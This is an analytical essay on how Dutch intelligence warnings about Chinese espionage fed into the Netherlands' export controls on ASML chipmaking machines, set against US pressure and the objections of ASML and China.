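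It is plausible that some intrusions remain undetected. The intruders at NXP went unnoticed for more than two years. In its report on 2024, the MIVD mentions Chinese hackers who stayed hidden in critical infrastructure in the United States for at least a year, and concludes that Western intelligence services and security companies have only a limited grip on the threat. *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), the NCTV's yearly assessment of cybersecurity for the government, also states that some attacks on Dutch organisations are still invisible. Spies who only want to copy files have good reason to avoid disrupting the systems they enter.

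The same estimate makes the size of the threat hard to check. The number of cases the public hears about depends on three things:

public cases = operations × share detected × share of those disclosed

A short list of public cases is compatible with both a small threat and a very large one, because outsiders do not know what share of operations defenders detect or what share of those they disclose. For example, if two operations are public, there were about eight in total if defenders detect half and disclose half of those, but about 200 if they detect a tenth and disclose a tenth of those. Intrusions discovered years later would be some evidence that many had gone unnoticed, but outsiders would have that evidence only if the victims disclosed them.

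Companies often have little obligation to disclose thefts. ASML's board said in 2019 that the XTAL case had not been material enough to mention in its accounts. Materiality depends on what investors need to know, and a theft can help China's chip industry or armed forces without noticeably affecting the victim's profits. The public record is therefore more useful for ruling out large financial losses than for measuring lost technological advantage.

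The law limits what the services can report publicly, and they also have practical reasons for secrecy. Publishing a detail such as the competition within a Chinese army unit could help China work out how the Dutch learned of it. Naming a hacked company could also warn the intruders that someone had found them.

Publishing can nevertheless be worth the risk. When the MIVD released its report on the malware in 2024, then defence minister Kajsa Ollongren said that attributing such espionage to China was important and would make countries more resilient. For the chip industry, the services could perhaps publish how many companies they warn each year without naming them. China might learn something even from that number about how much the services can see, but outsiders would get a first indication of whether the threat was growing.

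## How the warnings entered the case for export controls

The Dutch government has said publicly that the intelligence services' reporting is among the sources it uses to judge export licences. But it justified its licensing rule for chipmaking machines by citing the military use of advanced chips, and the rule's timing follows American policy more closely than it follows the Dutch warnings.

### The EUV licence of 2019

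The Dutch government first kept an ASML machine out of China before it had any national rule on such exports. EUV machines were already on the EU's dual-use list, so ASML needed a licence to export one. The government granted it a licence for a Chinese customer in 2018, but the licence lapsed in mid-2019 and the government did not renew it.

Reuters reported in January 2020 that US officials had spent months trying to stop the sale. According to its sources, when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, he received a US intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology. Shortly afterwards, the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence.

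If Reuters' sources are right, American intelligence played a part in the EUV decision. The AIVD and MIVD may also have advised the government, but any such advice would be secret. In written questions in the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, an MP treated the American pressure over EUV as established fact. That shows how widely people believe the account but is not further evidence for it.

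### What the minister told parliament

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip technology to China. A parliamentary committee then asked the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, for a letter on her own policy. Her reply of 1 December, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), contains the clearest public link between the intelligence services and export licences. She writes that the government assesses the risk of an export using both confidential and public sources, such as the joint threat assessment of state actors, published three days earlier, and information from AIVD and MIVD reports.

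That sentence is about dual-use goods in general. Schreinemacher then argues that the general approach is inadequate for chips, which are in everything from refrigerators to weapons, and describes an additional framework for chip technology. The cabinet had adopted it on 18 December 2020 and informed parliament in confidence the same day. The factors she lists include security risks, the position of Dutch companies and geopolitics. She does not mention the services in this part of the letter.

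The December letter had a confidential annex, and MPs received confidential briefings on 1 and 8 December. If the services supplied specific intelligence about China and chips, it was probably in the annex or the briefings. Later that month, Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement to limit exports of chip technology to China, and MPs asked which security risks the agreement addressed. The answers referred them back to the December letter and the briefing (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

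Schreinemacher announced the new controls on 8 March 2023 in another letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). It repeats the three aims of the 2020 framework, with slight changes:

1. preventing Dutch goods from contributing to unwanted end use, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction
2. preventing unwanted strategic dependence in the long term
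3. preserving Dutch technological leadership

The letter does not name China, the AIVD, the MIVD or ASML, though ASML is easy to recognise because Schreinemacher refers to the most advanced DUV immersion machines. The only foreign country it names is Russia, which could block a proposal in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The MP Derk Jan Eppink asked the minister, Schreinemacher, why she had left out China. She replied in their written exchange, *Vragen van het lid Eppink* (2023), that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral. The licence requirement does apply to every destination outside the EU, but the outcome is less neutral because the government considers the country of destination, among other factors, when it decides on an application.

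The three aims closely match what the MIVD writes about the transfer of knowledge to China in its report on 2024, where it objects to unwanted end use, the loss of the Netherlands' strategic knowledge position and dependence on China. The resemblance suggests that the ministry and the services reason in the same way, but it does not show that the services came up with the aims, since the framework is more than four years older than the report.

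### The rule and its extensions

The licensing rule appeared in the government gazette on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It brought the best DUV machines under control by changing one number in the formula for the smallest feature a machine can print. The EU list set the process factor k at 0.35, which left immersion machines just outside the limit of 45 nanometres. In the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), k is 0.25:

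0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

A second condition excluded older machines: the rule covered immersion machines only if they could align a new pattern with an existing one to within 1.50 nanometres. Alignment matters most when a chipmaker splits a pattern over several exposures, because small errors between them ruin the chip. The rule also covered some equipment for depositing thin layers, and related parts, software and technology.

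The government has extended the rule twice. The first extension, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), took effect on 7 September 2024 and added machines with an alignment error of up to 2.40 nanometres, including ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The second, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), appeared on 15 January 2025 and took effect on 1 April. It added measuring and inspection equipment, more deposition and cleaning equipment, and upgrades that raise the output of a listed DUV machine by at least 1%. It also added software for optimising the patterns on DUV masks, broadly the kind of software that employees had taken from ASML for XTAL, although nothing in the explanatory note suggests that the theft was the reason.

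In all three explanatory notes, the ministry argues that uncontrolled exports of the equipment are a risk to public security because advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to certain military applications. In the 2023 note, it adds that there could be other significant long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies, but does not say what they are. The ministry does not mention China, ASML or the intelligence services in any of the notes.

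Technological leadership, the third aim in Schreinemacher's letter, is also missing from the legal justification, probably because EU law does not accept it as a ground for a national control. Much of what the intelligence services write about China concerns lost innovation and earnings. Those warnings could help the minister in parliament but were of little use in justifying the control legally.

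The ministers' public statements were shorter. Schreinemacher said that the government had acted "on national security grounds" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). Reinette Klever, trade minister from July 2024, cited "reasons of security" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). In answers to the Tweede Kamer in October 2024, the government attributed the first extension of the controls to a growing understanding that older machines could also help make chips for advanced military uses.

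This explanation is plausible. In September 2023, days after the original rule took effect, the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without EUV. The phone was on sale in shops, so the government did not need secret intelligence to draw the conclusion.

The government amended the rule again on 24 November 2025 through the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), published in the Staatscourant. Schreinemacher had set no end date in 2023, and the licence requirement very probably still applies in December 2026. Chinese chipmakers still cannot obtain EUV machines.

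### What the services say about their own role

In its report on 2024, the AIVD writes that it advises ministries on developing export restrictions and investment screening because these can stop some forms of unwanted technology transfer. The MIVD writes in its report on the same year that the two services have joint economic security teams, which contribute to measures the cabinet has taken against threats in that field.

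These are the most direct statements that intelligence helped shape export policy, and they cover the year in which the government first extended the chip rule. But neither service mentions that rule, and advice on "developing" restrictions could mean anything from naming the machines China most needs to commenting on a draft. Both reports also appeared after the last extension took effect in April 2025, so MPs could not have used them to question ministers while the rules were being made.

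### From a warning to a licence requirement

The argument that connects the services' view of China to the rule can be put in five steps:

1. China wants advanced chip technology and still depends on foreign suppliers for part of it.
2. Advanced chips improve weapons and other military equipment.
3. Civilian companies in China work so closely with the armed forces that a buyer's civilian status offers little assurance.
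4. A legal sale to a Chinese chipmaker may therefore benefit the armed forces.
5. The government should check each sale in advance and refuse those that carry too much risk.

The espionage warnings support the claim that China wants the technology. A state that hacks companies and recruits their experts presumably values what they know, and it would have less reason to hack and recruit if it could easily develop the same technology itself. But China's published plans and large purchases from ASML show the same interest, so the case for controls would lose little on this point without the warnings.

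The intelligence services contribute more to the claim about civilian buyers. If China's civilian and military sectors can no longer be told apart, as the MIVD believes, an ordinary commercial sale becomes a security problem. This analysis concerns how the Chinese state works, and it would hold even if China had never stolen anything from a Dutch company. Because it is general, it implies that a given machine could have a military use but does not show how likely that is.

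Whether to refuse a licence also depends on questions that cannot be answered from the warnings or the thefts at ASML, such as how long a refusal would delay China and how much it would cost ASML.

In a later policy letter, published by the Tweede Kamer, the government makes a more modest case for licensing. A licence requirement lets the state see what companies export and refuse a licence if it suspects unwanted end use. This case requires only a reasonable suspicion that some buyers pose a risk, which the intelligence services' reports provide.

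### Did American pressure decide the matter?

A rival explanation is that the Netherlands acted because the United States wanted it to. *Dutch slap further restrictions on chip technology exports*, a Dutch News report from March 2023, describes the cabinet as apparently responding to US pressure. The order of events supports this explanation.

| Date | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Presses the Dutch to stop the EUV sale | Does not renew the EUV licence |
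| December 2020 | | Adopts a framework for chip exports |
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of chip technology to China | |
| January 2023 | Reportedly reaches an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan | |
| March–September 2023 | | Announces and introduces the DUV rule |
| October 2023 | Extends its own rules to older DUV machines | |
| September 2024 | | Extends its rule to the same machines |
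| December 2024 | Tightens its rules on chipmaking equipment | |
| January–April 2025 | | Announces and introduces the second extension |

Each Dutch rule came within a year of an American one, while the Dutch warnings changed little from year to year. The AIVD had already called China the greatest threat to economic security in its report on 2021, and it is hard to see why that would lead to a rule in 2023 and extensions in 2024 and 2025. The services jointly investigated the chip sector in 2023, but the MIVD did not publish the outcome until spring 2024. Ministers may have seen early findings, though Schreinemacher had already announced the rule in March 2023.

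The extension of Dutch export controls in September 2024 shows how American pressure could work. Under the American rules of October 2023, a foreign DUV machine with an alignment error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres could need an American licence if it had even a small amount of US content and was going to an advanced chip factory in China. The rules exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself. The Dutch extension covered the same range, and ASML said it would apply to the Dutch government for these licences instead of the American one. The Netherlands thus adopted an American limit but regained control over ASML's exports.

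Schreinemacher did not deny that other countries had influenced her. In the March 2023 letter, she wrote that the government had concluded from technological developments and talks with international partners that more controls were necessary. She had earlier declined to tell parliament what those partners wanted, because the talks were confidential.

The cabinet adopted its framework in December 2020, almost two years before the US restrictions of October 2022. This is the strongest evidence that American pressure alone does not explain the Dutch controls. But the framework came after the dispute over EUV, so it may itself have been a response to American concerns. The Dutch also did not copy the US rules outright, and they decide on each application separately.

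US pressure probably explains when the Netherlands acted and which machines it restricted, but the security argument was not necessarily a pretext. Dutch ministers could have agreed with the Americans about the risk and still preferred to wait because of what the controls would cost ASML. In that case, the intelligence services' warnings would have made it easier for them to agree to the controls.

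### The objections of ASML and China

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, complained to the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2022 that the company had already given up EUV sales to China while American companies still did good business there. A month later, he told Bloomberg that China would eventually develop its own machines if it could not buy them. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the American-led restrictions were becoming more economically motivated and harder to present as a matter of national security.

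The government answered the complaint about fairness by saying that it had chosen the controls "surgically" and taken the international level playing field into account. It also told the Tweede Kamer that it keeps in very close contact with companies when drawing up such measures. Its reply to the charge of economic motives was in effect the one Klever gave for the extension that same month, that she had acted for security reasons.

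Wennink's prediction is harder to answer, because controls do give China a stronger reason to build its own machines. They could still be worthwhile if they gain enough time. Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese manufacturers had not made significant progress, which suggests that the controls have gained some time, although ASML has reason to play down its competitors.

The Chinese government objected in March 2023 that the Netherlands was interfering in normal trade. In September 2024, its commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries into tightening their controls. In *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, Schreinemacher (2023) responded to a press report of a Chinese warning by repeating that the measures were country-neutral. She added that the Netherlands was discussing them with other countries, including China.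 She also had a commercial reason to keep talking, since trade between the two countries was worth €73 billion in 2021.

When asked in 2024 whether the government wanted to limit ASML's exports to China, Klever (2024) said no, because the rule was meant to control exports, not restrict them. This is legally correct, but a control that never led to a refusal would not serve its stated purpose. In another set of answers, Klever (2024) declined to say whether China had threatened to close its market to ASML, citing the confidentiality of diplomatic talks. She therefore left the accusation of American coercion largely unanswered in public.

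### Covert acquisition and DeepSeek

The AIVD and MIVD support export restrictions but also expect them to push other states towards covert means. In its report on 2025, the AIVD makes this point about Dutch and EU protection of unique knowledge in general. The MIVD had made it about China a year earlier, naming export controls and investment screening as causes.

Neither service gives figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The AIVD writes that its research in 2025 gave it insight into disguised investments, the evasion of export restrictions and the theft of trade secrets. Complete lithography machines are probably a small part of this problem. As Schreinemacher told Eppink, a buyer cannot simply move one to another site, and needs staff from the Netherlands to set it up. Parts, software and technical data are much easier to pass on.

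The side effect also makes it harder to use later warnings as an argument for controls. If a minister cited a rise in espionage after 2023 as a reason to tighten controls further, that rise would not be independent evidence of the threat, because the existing controls may have caused it.

A remark in the same report raises doubts about how much export controls can achieve. The AIVD writes that China lags behind the West in making very advanced chips but is still capable of remarkable achievements. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI program that could compete with the most advanced Western ones although its developers used less advanced chips.

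If good software can make up for weaker chips, denying China the best lithography machines will hold it back less than the ministry's explanatory notes imply. But DeepSeek is weak evidence about lithography controls, because it reported training its model on Nvidia chips, which a Taiwanese company manufactures, and not on chips from Chinese factories. It is better evidence about the limits of controls on chips.

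### Other uses of the same warnings

The services' warnings also supported measures that follow from them more directly than export controls do. One is investment screening, which addresses the takeovers the services describe. Schreinemacher mentions it in both of her letters as part of the same effort to protect chip technology. The wider espionage law of 2025 matches the warnings even more closely, because it lets prosecutors act against the intelligence activities that the AIVD investigates.

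A temporary law in force since July 2024 is meant to help the intelligence services use hacking and cable interception more effectively against countries with offensive cyber programmes. In 2026, the government proposed wider powers for the services as part of its revision of the 2017 intelligence act. The services have a direct interest in that proposal, since the MIVD writes that the current act leaves them too slow to counter foreign threats.
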